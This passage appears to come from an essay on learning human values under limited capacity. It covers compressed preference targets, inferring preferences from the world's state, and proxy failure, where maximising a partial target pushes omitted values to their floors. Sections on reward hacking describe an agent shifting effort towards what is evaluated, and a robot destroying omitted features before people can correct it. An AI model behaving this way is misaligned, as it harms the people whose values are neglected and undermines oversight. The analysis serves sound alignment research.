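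Finding a good value of $\beta$ still takes a search, and the researchers tested a range of values. They also tried raising it automatically as the agent became more certain. With 50 arms, this helped markedly when rewards were 0 or 1, and only slightly otherwise. A follow-up, Arumugam and Van Roy's *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021), has the agent also favour arms for what they would reveal about its target. The researchers acknowledge that a simplified target should not be expected to compete with the best policy. In their example, someone who wants to train a Go program entirely on a phone may accept a much weaker player so that training finishes.

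### Simplifying the world instead of the goal

Agents often plan with a model of how the world works, and this model can be simplified in a similar way. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of satisficing, observed that people can either settle for a good-enough solution to a realistic problem or find the best solution to a simplified one. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) takes the second approach. Its agent compresses its beliefs about the world into a simpler model, then acts as well as possible according to that model. The designer can set a tolerable level of error and get the simplest model that meets it, or set a capacity in bits and get the most useful model that fits. The results are theoretical, and they depend on an upper limit on how much performance the agent gives up to gain information, which the paper leaves for later work to establish.

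The motivating example is an agent that faces $N$ problems at once, where the $n$-th problem is worth at most $1/n$. An agent that pursues the full truth would keep learning about the thousandth problem, even though it is worth at most a thousandth. Learning only the first few seems sensible if the stakes fall fast enough that the rest are negligible in total. With 1,000 problems, the first ten are worth at most about 2.9 in total and the other 990 about 4.6, so the rest are not negligible. If the $n$-th problem were worth at most $1/n^2$ instead, the totals would be about 1.55 and 0.09, and ignoring the other 990 would be safe.

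Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, simplifies what the agent perceives, building on earlier work with colleagues. His method watches an expert and groups together situations in which the expert behaves similarly. It balances the number of bits needed to identify the agent's current group against how much the agent's behaviour differs from the expert's, again with a multiplier $\beta$. He tested it on Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid of four connected rooms in which the agent must get from one corner to the opposite one. The agent did much worse than the expert when all positions were in a single group, but two groups were enough for it to do nearly as well. At a $\beta$ of 1, the method found four groups, roughly one for each direction in which the expert moved. Higher values produced many more groups but did not improve the agent's behaviour.

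Abel then gave these groupings to a standard learning algorithm that had to learn a route to the goal. After 100 attempts, the algorithm did best with the grouping from a $\beta$ of 1 and worse with coarser or finer ones. After 1,000 attempts, the algorithm with no grouping had overtaken every version with one. It can eventually learn the best route, but a fixed grouping limits an agent to the best route that the grouping allows.

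A simplification that looks natural to people can also be bad. When Abel treated each room in a larger version of the grid as a single situation, learning collapsed. An agent that detects only which room it is in has to follow the same rule everywhere in that room, so it cannot steer towards the door.

If a fixed simplification helps at first and hurts later, the agent needs to know when to refine it. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) proves that the error in an agent's estimate of how well it can do is at most a constant times the sum of the error left in solving the simplified problem and the error caused by simplifying. The paper proposes that the agent should start with a coarse version and move to a finer one once the solving error has fallen to about the size of the simplifying error, because more practice on the coarse version then gains little.

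Rosas tested the rule on small problems in which every combination of situation and action fits in a table. In a version of Four Rooms, the agent reached optimal performance with a description that effectively distinguished 32 per cent of the combinations. It needed 16 per cent in a taxi problem and 13 per cent in a problem about finding a key and opening a door. Exact simplification, which merges only equivalent combinations, kept 95, 33 and 20 per cent. The rule can simplify further because it allows errors that don't change which action is best. The safe amount of simplification varied, and in the taxi problem the coarsest versions lost too much to be useful.

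### Cheap feedback with a little expert feedback

Learning a proxy first can also reduce the data needed to learn the full target. In medicine, education and law, expert judgements are scarce but ordinary people's ratings are plentiful. Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* that proxy feedback can reduce the number of expert examples needed if it meets certain conditions.

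The main condition is that when the proxy gives similar answers to two questions, the expert does too. Formally, the distance between the expert's answers is at most a constant times the distance between the proxy's. Suppose trainee doctors are the proxy and a senior doctor is the expert. If the trainees consistently swap two treatments, recommending each where the other is right, their data still separates the two groups of patients, and a few examples from the senior doctor are enough to reveal the swap. But if the trainees recommend the same treatment to both groups, the difference has to be learned entirely from the senior doctor's examples.

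Zhu and colleagues also require that the proxy give every answer the expert would give, though not necessarily to the same questions. Finally, a small set of numbers must be enough to describe the proxy's answers. The learner can then use the plentiful proxy data to find this compact description and save the expert data for learning how to correct it. Learning in fewer dimensions takes far fewer examples. At ten points per dimension, covering five dimensions takes 100,000 combinations, while covering two takes 100.

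These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so proxy data that fails them may still help. They show that a proxy can be badly wrong and still useful, as long as it preserves the distinctions that matter to the expert. In the earlier medical advice example, feedback from raters who miss a dangerous dose would fail the main condition. Checking for such failures is hard because it requires expert answers to questions that the proxy treats as the same.

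### When the learner cannot see the reward

The bandit agents can see how well they are doing because, in Arumugam and Van Roy's general framework, the designer supplies a reward function that scores each observation. A value learner has to learn what counts as reward, so it cannot observe the shortfall it is supposed to limit.

A designer can handle some of this mathematically by treating people's values as part of the unknown environment, so that each possible world includes a possible value system, and then running the same algorithm. But the learner still needs an assumption about how feedback relates to values, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give. The guarantee also weakens as feedback becomes less informative. If each label carries a hundredth of the information for the same regret, $\Gamma$ is a hundred times larger and the learning term in the bound is ten times larger.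 If people overlook a difference entirely, there may be no finite $\Gamma$.

The learner also needs a measure of error. Abel notes, following earlier work by Tishby and colleagues, that the choice of distortion measure determines what counts as relevant information. Rotating a photograph changes most of its pixels, so a pixel-by-pixel measure gives a large error even though the picture shows the same things. For a bandit, missed reward is an obvious measure. For human preferences, choosing the measure means deciding how bad different mistakes are, which is a large part of what the learner was supposed to discover. Rosas's rule has a similar difficulty, since a learner can refine its target at the right time only if it can estimate how much the current simplification is hurting its results.

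Suppose the caterer's noodles come with peanut sauce and the guest has a nut allergy. The caterer considered two kinds of guest, one who loves spice and one who hates it, and neither had an allergy. The noodles therefore score 0.8 with both, and their estimated shortfall is small. Raising $\beta$ would only lead the caterer to ask more about spice.

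## Which details does the best compression throw away?

The caterer missed the nut allergy because it wasn't among the possibilities considered. A learner can also lose a preference it knows about, if the best encoding in a few bits leaves that preference out.

Suppose each person's rating of a chat assistant's answer is a weighted sum of its speed, politeness and avoidance of harm. The weights vary independently from person to person, each following a bell curve (Gaussian distribution). The learner has the average weights and a few bits to record how a particular person's weights differ from them. Distortion is the average squared error in its predictions of that person's ratings.

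A wrong weight causes errors only when answers differ in the feature it applies to. If every answer is equally polite, a wrong politeness weight does no damage. With independent features, each measured from its average, the distortion is

$$\sum_i s_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[(w_i-\hat{w}_i)^2\right]$$

Here $w_i$ is the person's weight on feature $i$, $\hat{w}_i$ is the recorded version, and $s_i$ is the variance of the feature in the data. If feature $i$ gets no bits, the learner uses the average weight, so the expected squared error is $v_i$, the variance of the weight across people. The feature then adds $p_i = v_i s_i$ to the distortion.

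Each bit can reduce the squared error in a Gaussian weight to a quarter, so $R_i$ bits leave an error of $p_i\,2^{-2R_i}$. A small fraction of a bit removes a fixed proportion of a feature's remaining error, so it does the most good on the feature with the most error left. The learner should therefore start with the largest product, continue until that feature's error has fallen to the level of the runner-up, then divide further bits equally between the two, and so on. When the bits run out, every feature that received any has the same remaining error, $\theta$:

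$$R_i = \max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{p_i}{\theta}\right) \qquad\qquad D_i = \min(p_i,\ \theta)$$

A feature whose product is below $\theta$ gets no bits. Engineers call this rule reverse water-filling. In *Analog-to-Digital Compression*, Kipnis, Eldar and Goldsmith (2018) picture water rising to the level $\theta$ against columns as tall as the variances. The water represents the error, and the parts of the columns above it are worth recording. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) notes that under heavy enough compression, only the tallest column gets any bits.

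### Three features and three bits

| Feature | Variance of weight across people | Variance of feature in the data | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Politeness | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Avoiding harm | 25 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

People differ more in how they weigh harm than in how they weigh speed or politeness. But the answers in the data hardly differ in how harmful they are, perhaps because the developers had already filtered out the harmful ones.

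With three bits, the first goes to speed and reduces its error from 16 to 4. Politeness also has an error of 4, so speed and politeness each get one of the remaining two bits, which reduces both errors to 1. Harm gets no bits because its product is only 0.25. The total error is 2.25, the lowest possible for a three-bit code on this data.

Suppose the developers then give the assistant new tools, so its possible actions differ far more in the harm they do. The harm feature's variance rises from 0.01 to 4, and its product to 100. The old code's error is now $1 + 1 + 100 = 102$. If the learner recodes the same three bits for deployment, $\theta$ is 5. Harm gets 2.16 bits, speed gets 0.84 and politeness gets none, for a total error of 14.

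| Code | Speed | Politeness | Harm | Error on old data | Error in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.25 | 120 |
| 3 bits, fitted to old data | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.25 | 102 |
| 5 bits, fitted to old data | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 100.5 |
| 8 bits, fitted to old data | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.19 | 25.1 |
| 3 bits, fitted to deployment | 0.84 | 0 | 2.16 | 9.01 | 14 |

Adding capacity helps only slowly. A code fitted to the old data allocates nothing to harm until speed and politeness have used five bits, and even with eight bits it does worse in deployment than a code with three well-allocated bits. Testing on the old data wouldn't reveal the problem, because the three-bit code that does worse in deployment has only a quarter of the other's error there, so a designer comparing the two would pick it.

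Real preference data can have this kind of gap. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among chatbot answers that expressed different values, and found wide disagreement within every country. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. When a model produced four answers, as it might for people to compare, the set included one with traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average, and one that stressed economic and physical security 30 per cent of the time. If a bereaved user would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, but all four answers are secular, their choice can't reveal that preference. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help. Asking one model for "four responses that represent diverse values" raised the two figures to 60 and 53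 per cent, and standard training methods then learned these preferences much better. In the terms of the example, the new prompt increased the variance of the neglected features in the data.

Annotators also seem to favour different traits in different datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores how strongly they favour each one. Politeness scored 0.14 and 0.15 in two datasets but only 0.01 in votes from a chatbot arena. A learner that could store only a few bits and was trained only on arena votes would therefore gain little by using any of them on politeness. The score alone doesn't show whether arena voters are indifferent to politeness or rarely saw answers that differed in it.

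### What the learner does with no bits

A learner that allocates no bits to harm still gives it the average weight. Shifting that average doesn't change how many bits a given squared error requires (*Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling*, 2026). If everyone gave harm a weight of exactly 10, the learner could use 10 for everyone and be right in any deployment without needing any bits. Compression discards how people differ from the average. With an average weight of 10 and a variance of 25, about one person in six has a weight above 15, and the learner treats them as if their weight were 10.

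But data in which harm hardly varies is a poor source even for the average weight used as the default. In the earlier rating example, an estimate from 50 ratings was typically off by about 0.14. For a feature with a hundredth of the variance, it would be off by about 1.4.

The calculation also assumes that the learner encodes many people's weights together, since fractions of a bit make sense only in that case, and the formula gives the limit as the number of people grows. A learner that encodes each weight separately, in whole bits, can do no better than about 3.6 on the old data, instead of 2.25, although harm still gets no bits.

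The other idealisation is that preferences are independent. If people who care more about politeness also tend to care more about harm, a bit about politeness carries some information about harm. With a correlation of 0.8, one bit about politeness could reduce the harm error in deployment from 100 to 52. Kipnis and colleagues rewrite correlated components as independent combinations and then apply the same rule. A preference can therefore be retained under heavy compression if it correlates with preferences that vary a lot, but the approximation will then be inaccurate for people who don't fit the pattern.

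### Choosing the error measure

Squared error in predicted ratings counts a mistake about harm the same as an equally large mistake about speed, but a designer can weight them differently. Kipnis and colleagues mention audio compression, where engineers weight the error at each frequency by how much that frequency matters to the ear. *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) derives a weighted version of reverse water-filling for cases where the encoder can observe only something related to what matters.

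Suppose the designer of the assistant counts harm errors 100 times as heavily. Harm's product on the old data becomes 25, and the three bits split into 1.55 for harm, 1.23 for speed and 0.23 for politeness. The error in deployment is then about 17.5. The best possible error is 14, which would have required a multiplier of 400, so the designer's guess was too low by a factor of four but added only about 3.5 to the error. Even a multiplier of ten reduces the error from 102 to 57.

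An average can also hide a rare disaster. Harm's contribution of 0.25 on the old data could come from small errors everywhere, or from an error of 100 in one outcome out of 400 and none in the rest. An average also reflects outcomes as often as they occur in the data, whereas a system that searches for high scores may drive a feature missing from its target to its minimum.

The alternative is to judge a code by its worst error. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a measure for an agent that plans with a simplified model of the world. The measure is the largest squared gap, across all situations and actions, between an action's value in the true model and its value in the simplified one. Rare situations count as much as common ones. If the assistant's designer judges codes by the one outcome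 in 400, harm's product is 100 and the best split is the one for deployment.

Keeping the worst-case error low takes many bits, however. Suppose there are 1,000 different rare harms, each with a product of 100 in its own worst outcome. Reducing the largest error from 100 to 25 takes one bit for each harm, or 1,000 bits. If the learner omits even one of those bits, the largest error is still 100. A strict worst-case measure therefore leaves almost no room to simplify, and it still covers only the harms that somebody has thought to include.

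### Values people refuse to trade

Both measures assume that people weigh features against one another. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied values that people resist trading off, particularly for money. They proposed that such values express absolute rules about actions rather than judgements about consequences, and noted that this makes them awkward for government agencies that try to optimise. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) reported brain-imaging evidence that people do not represent sacred values as costs and benefits.

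One could give a protected value infinite weight. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues observe that people with protected values appear to act as if they did this, but the researchers doubt that the idea is coherent. An infinite weight also makes the error infinite whenever there is any uncertainty about how an action bears on the protected value, so the error measure can no longer rank one code above another.

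A protected value is simpler to store as a rule. *Big Data in Insurance* summarises research finding that some people refuse any compromise on such a value, while others set extremely high thresholds for trading it. A rule can represent a refusal, and a large but finite weight can represent a high threshold.

Rules can also take few bits to store, which is the best argument against the worry that compression discards what matters most morally. Lim and Baron give "do not kill" as an example of the general rules behind protected values. As plain text it takes 88 bits, and a learner that already has the concept needs far fewer to select it. Suppose there are twenty such prohibitions, and 95 per cent of people hold each one. Recording which of them a person holds takes at most 5.7 bits on average. Assuming that everyone holds all twenty takes no bits per person and is wrong about one prohibition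 in twenty on average. Widely shared prohibitions could therefore be among the last things that a compressed target loses. A prohibition that only 5 per cent of people hold, such as a minority's dietary law, could be among the first, because assuming that nobody holds it is the default that needs the fewest corrections.

Some evidence suggests that concern about harm can survive compression of real data. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took 550,000 comparisons and, for each one, subtracted a reward model's internal description of the rejected answer from its description of the chosen one. They looked for the directions in which these differences varied most, which are the directions that reverse water-filling would record first. With the larger of two reward models, the top direction alone picked the safer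 answer 88.6 per cent of the time, better than any of the next 99. The best directions for humour ranked eighth and thirty-eighth.

But the training data included a safety dataset, so its examples varied in harmfulness by design. The reward models had also already learned from human preferences. Luo and colleagues' result suggests that a concern can dominate when developers deliberately include it in the data, which is the reverse of the three-feature example.

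Storing a prohibition as an absolute rule loses its exceptions. Baron and Leshner asked people with protected values to think of cases in which a trade would be acceptable, and many then stopped calling the value absolute. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* quotes the conclusion that these values are "strong opinions, weakly held", and suggests that some of them exaggerate a moral rule because people haven't imagined the exceptions. On this view, a person who says "never" is already simplifying their preferences, and a system that enforced every "never" literally would sometimes act against people's true utility, which is what they would conclude on full consideration.

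People's behaviour is also an imperfect guide to their values. Baron and Leshner accept that people who endorse protected values break them in practice, but argue that the values still matter for policy. A learner that saw only actions would see people trade off such values constantly. The way researchers ask can also change the answer. In *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin (2007) used two methods to test whether people with protected values care less about quantities, such as how many lives or species are at stake. Only one method reproduced earlier findings that they do.

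### Reading preferences from the state of the world

To choose an error measure that preserves information about harm, someone must already know that harm matters. This makes the problem circular for a value learner, though not for Arumugam and Van Roy's bandit agent. A rough multiplier on the right feature did nearly as well as the exact one, which partly eases the problem. The designer needs to know which features to protect and roughly how much, but not each person's weights. Killing and fraud are easy to identify as features that need protection, but it is harder to protect features that nobody thinks to list.

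*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that such omissions are common because people forget to mention preferences that their surroundings already satisfy. Someone who sends a household robot to the far door doesn't add that it should avoid the vase on the way. But the vase is still intact after people have walked around it for some time, which suggests that they care about it. Suppose that a careful person would never break it, while someone who didn't care would have a 50% chance of breaking it on each trip. After ten trips, the vase would be 1,024 times as likely to be intact if the person was careful.

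Reverse water-filling doesn't record features that hardly vary. But according to Shah and colleagues, if a feature could easily have varied and didn't, people may have worked to keep it fixed.

Their algorithm considers possible sets of weights. For each, it assumes that the person acted roughly in line with those weights and adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state. It then chooses the weights that make the present state most probable, taking into account how plausible they were beforehand, and combines them with the robot's instructions. The algorithm needs a list of features and a model of how the world works. Without a model of how easily vases break, for example, it couldn't distinguish a vase that was intact because the person had been careful from one that was intact by luck.

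Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds. The robot walked around the vase without being told to. It also avoided stepping on a moving toy train. A robot using a simpler method, which penalised every change to the surroundings, immediately broke the train to stop it moving. In another test, the train was running and one of two batteries was gone. The algorithm inferred that the person wanted the train to run, and the robot used the remaining battery to keep it going.

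The method failed when the person had no reason to go near the vase. An intact vase was then no evidence that the person cared about it, and the robot broke it on the way to its own goal. When the algorithm was not given the person's starting point, it accounted for every possible one. Some of the resulting routes would have required the person to avoid the vase, so the robot avoided it too.

In a follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to simulated robots with far too many possible pasts to list. They trained networks to work backwards from the present to likely earlier actions. In some cases, the system could reproduce a skill, such as a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, from a single snapshot. But one snapshot contains too little information to show which features matter, so the researchers had to learn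 the features separately. They also caution that the state of the world can't fully replace human supervision. If Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, its state is a poor guide to how clean he would like it to be.

The present state also gives little evidence of preferences that people satisfy without effort. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but it contains oxygen in spite of what they do, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor limitation for household robots, but one that may become important for more capable systems.

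## What happens to the values a simplified target leaves out?

A system that never infers that people want oxygen in the atmosphere has no reason to keep it there, and would remove it if doing so helped with something in its target. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this situation mathematically. In the model, fully maximizing a target that includes only some of the features people value reduces every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

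In the model, true utility $U$ rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. A designer gives a robot a subset proxy, which rises with each feature it includes. Resources are limited, so a state of the world $s$ is feasible only if a constraint function $C(s)$ is at most zero, and raising any feature raises $C(s)$. Each feature also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as these limits allow. The designer knows nothing else about how the robot will behave.

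### Why omitted features end at their floors

The robot ends up lowering every feature the proxy omits to its floor. If an omitted feature were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy. It could then raise the proxy by spending those resources on a feature the proxy counts. The original state was therefore not the best one for the proxy, so the robot would not have settled there.

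Neth points out that this proof does not require true utility to depend on the features in the proxy. It therefore also covers proxies that people choose because they usually accompany something valuable. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, from which Neth takes the term "proxy failure", opens in Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a reward for every dead rat. They wanted fewer living rats, but the reward depended only on the number of dead ones. Anyone who bred rats for the reward would have delivered more dead rats without reducing the number of living ones.

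A feature that the target omits can fall to its minimum without any overall loss. Suppose a charity divides its money between two vaccines, and each dollar does twice as much good when spent on the second. If the charity's target counts only the second vaccine, the first gets nothing, and that is the best use of the money. To show that a proxy does harm, one also has to show that the omitted features were worth keeping.

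### A recommender system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that ranks content for its users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

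Suppose the site starts with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being:

| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare resources left | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

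At first, raising the proxy also raises true utility. The system uses spare resources, then trades away some diversity and well-being that the site can lose without much harm. After the third row, the same kind of trade does harm, but the proxy keeps rising. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, true utility also rose and then fell, and it ended below its starting level whichever two features the proxy included.

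They then prove a general theorem about when this happens. It concerns the set of states that are affordable and have a true utility of at least $u$:

$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s)\ge u\}$$

The condition is that this set is compact for every $u$. Here, compact means that the set includes its boundary and that no feature can increase or decrease without limit within it. Loosely, anyone who keeps pushing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that either requires more resources than are available or is worse than $u$. The condition must hold even without the floors.

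If the condition holds and the floor of an omitted feature is low enough, maximising a subset proxy will eventually push true utility down to any given level or below, however low, and keep it there. Conversely, if every subset proxy carries this danger, the sets must be compact. Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds when returns diminish, meaning that each further unit of a feature adds less and less true utility relative to the resources it uses.

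### What the theorem misses

Neth accepts that omitted features end at their minimum values, but he argues that the compactness theorem explains poorly when this does harm. His main example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Neither can fall below zero, true utility is $x + y$, and the resource limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is $x$ alone.

The table gives the most happiness that the limit allows at each level of beauty:

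| Beauty ($y$) | Most happiness ($x$) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The top row shows the best achievable state, and the bottom row shows the state reached by optimizing the proxy. Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness, but a system that ignores beauty will still give it up. If both features start at 3, true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to about 4.25, even though the system has eliminated beauty.

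The theorem's condition holds here, yet maximising the proxy lowers true utility from one starting point and raises it from the other. The theorem guarantees a loss only if the floor is low enough. If beauty could fall to −10, true utility would end at about −5.7 from either start. With a floor of zero, beauty stops falling sooner. The recommender system has a similar limit. If a site began with a true utility of 12, maximising the proxy would raise it to 14.1.

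Neth also objects that the condition is too strict, because it excludes every true utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below some level $u$, the set in the theorem contains every feasible state, including states in which some feature is arbitrarily low, so it is not compact. But there may well be a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail even then. Neth gives an example by rescaling $x + y$ with an S-shaped curve that keeps it between 0 and 1. The ranking of outcomes stays the same and the proxy still leads to the same corner, but the theorem no longer applies.

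If beauty had stayed near 3 in all the data, the best compression would leave it out, as with harm in the earlier three-feature example. But here the omission causes problems even without an outside change, because the system itself drives beauty down.

### Two conditions on balance

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that directly describe the value of the omitted features. One, Minimal Balance, holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy pushes all of them to their minimums, so it cannot lead to a best state when the condition holds. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, in which case the condition amounts to assuming that a fair bargain would give something to at least one of the people left out of the negotiation.

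Missing the best possible state is a mild failure, since almost everything people do misses it. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted feature is above its floor now and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than if the system had done nothing. In the example with happiness and beauty, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, while Actual Balance holds when both features start at 3 but not when they start at 2.

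Both conditions require less of true utility than the theorem does. Minimal Balance requires only that there be a fact about which states are best. Actual Balance also requires some ranking of states, but no numerical values. Neth thinks Actual Balance is plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and he cites Chesterton's Fence, the advice not to remove a fence before learning why somebody put it up.

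Whether Actual Balance is plausible depends on how much the system can produce. Neth treats the limit on resources as given, but a very capable system might raise it. If the limit in his example rose from 20 to 100, the proxy would lead to a true utility of 6.63. That is slightly better than the starting state, with both features at 3, but far below the 11.3 that would then be possible. Actual Balance is most plausible for features that nothing else can replace. If true utility were happiness multiplied by beauty, no amount of happiness would make up for a complete lack of beauty.

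### How long is the long run?

These results concern the end point of optimisation and don't establish when it is reached. The proofs don't restrict the path either, so true utility might rise for decades first or fall from the first step. Neth acknowledges the old objection to such results, Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but replies that it would be foolish to count on dying before the proxy fails. He thinks proxy failure is more likely in AI systems because developers often optimise them heavily in training. A widely deployed system would also do more damage if its proxy failed.

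A system might never optimise its proxy that far. A commenter on the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, doubted that an expected utility maximiser is a good model of what AI systems will be like by default. Neth notes that the assumption is controversial and sets the debate aside.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study a milder case, in which an agent partly shares its designer's values and partly follows its evaluation. They adapt a result that the economists Holmström and Milgrom published in 1991, which is that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among different aspects of quality. If $w$ is the true importance of an aspect, $r$ is its weight in the evaluation and $\lambda$ is the share of the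 agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives, the agent acts as if the importance were

$$\lambda r + (1-\lambda)w \ \text{ if evaluated,} \qquad (1-\lambda)w \ \text{ if not}$$

Suppose a coding assistant divides 100 units of effort between passing tests and writing readable code. The two matter equally, the quality of each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation measures only the tests but gives them their true weight. The ideal split is 50 units each. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, readability gets 20 units and the total value falls by about 5 per cent. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, it gets one unit and the total falls by 23 per cent. So an agent that keeps some concern for the omitted feature still gives it some effort, but too little.

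Wang and Huang add that work on one aspect can also improve related aspects that the target omits. Careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence, for example, so an agent graded only on accuracy will also become more coherent. This reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, makes the strong assumption that lowering an omitted feature always frees resources. A factory run only to maximize output still needs workers healthy enough to produce it, so it would not reduce their health to the minimum unless it stopped needing them.

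The list of omitted features may also grow as agents become more capable. Wang and Huang assume that each tool an agent can use, and each pair of tools that interact, adds one thing to check. If all pairs interact, ten tools produce 55 things to check and 100 tools produce 5,050. A team that can run five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. Wang and Huang propose experiments to test their predictions but do not report any.

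### Is it worth learning the full values?

Neth gives a rule for choosing between maximising a proxy and maximising true utility. The ideal proxy loss, which is the regret from pursuing the proxy, is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the state the proxy leads to. If the effort of learning and maximising true utility would reduce utility by $c$, it is better than maximising the proxy only if $c$ is less than this loss. The actual proxy loss uses the present state in place of the best feasible one, so it is negative if the proxy improves on the present.

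In the example with happiness and beauty, the ideal proxy loss is about 2.4. The actual proxy loss is 1.75 if both features start at 3, and −0.25 if they start at 2. People therefore have three options:

| Both features start at | Do nothing | Maximise the proxy | Learn and maximise true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 − $c$ |
| 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 6.64 − $c$ |

If $c$ is 2, learning the full values leaves 4.64, which beats the proxy from either start. But people who start at 3 would do even better by changing nothing, and they should learn the full values only if $c$ is below 0.64. If $c$ is 3, people who start at 2 should use the proxy. Neth's rule is therefore only part of the decision, because learning the full values may not improve on the present even when $c$ is below the proxy loss.

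The rule is also hard to apply, since calculating the loss exactly requires the true utility function that the designer was trying to do without. A rough estimate might be enough if the designer can tell that an omitted feature is irreplaceable, or that its floor is close to its present value. Neth's rule also assumes that the designer could obtain the true utility function with enough effort. He doubts that this is generally possible. He thinks a function broad enough to capture what people value is too complicated to write down, so anyone who wants to make decisions by maximising a function would have to use a simpler one that is open to proxy failure.

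### Holding the omitted features fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest forbidding the robot to change anything its target leaves out. If the omitted features stay fixed, true utility rises and falls with any proxy that values the remaining features correctly. In the example with happiness and beauty, holding beauty at 3 lets happiness rise to 3.58, which gives a true utility of 6.58, 0.06 below the best possible. Holding beauty at 2 gives a true utility of 6.

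Designers often leave features out because they cannot measure them or have not thought of them. Neth objects that holding such features constant may be difficult or impossible, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the set of omitted features is presumably large and unknown. A designer could tell the robot to change as little as possible overall, but this can backfire. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a robot broke a toy train to stop it moving.

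### Changing the proxy

A designer could also update the proxy as priorities shift. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the true utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. At the start of the recommender example, revenue and engagement are three times as sensitive as diversity and well-being, so they are the right features to promote. When all four scores reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop. A designer who keeps the original proxy then loses almost a third of the site's value.

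Updating the proxy does not help if the robot can waste resources. In the worst case, the robot destroys much of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone can react, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices omitted features only to improve the proxy. If the proxy contains the most sensitive features, small changes by such a robot are improvements. The robot must also work slowly enough for people to revise the proxy in time, and must not interfere when they do. To reach the best state, the designer must combine both remedies by always putting the most and least sensitive features in the proxy while the robot holds the others fixed.

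Neth replies that this requires people to measure every feature, since any of them may eventually need to enter the proxy. They would also have to measure true utility to work out the sensitivities. If they could do all that, it is unclear why they would need a proxy. The proof of convergence also assumes compactness, which he rejects. He still agrees that changing proxies can sometimes prevent failure. Noticing that a website's content has become monotonous is much easier than writing down a complete utility function, although it comes too late if the damage is permanent.

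Using several proxies offers some protection. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) examines whether a learner that succeeds on the proxies it observes also succeeds on others it has not observed. Neth worries that a whole set of proxies can share the same gap. For example, ten measures of happiness would not protect beauty.

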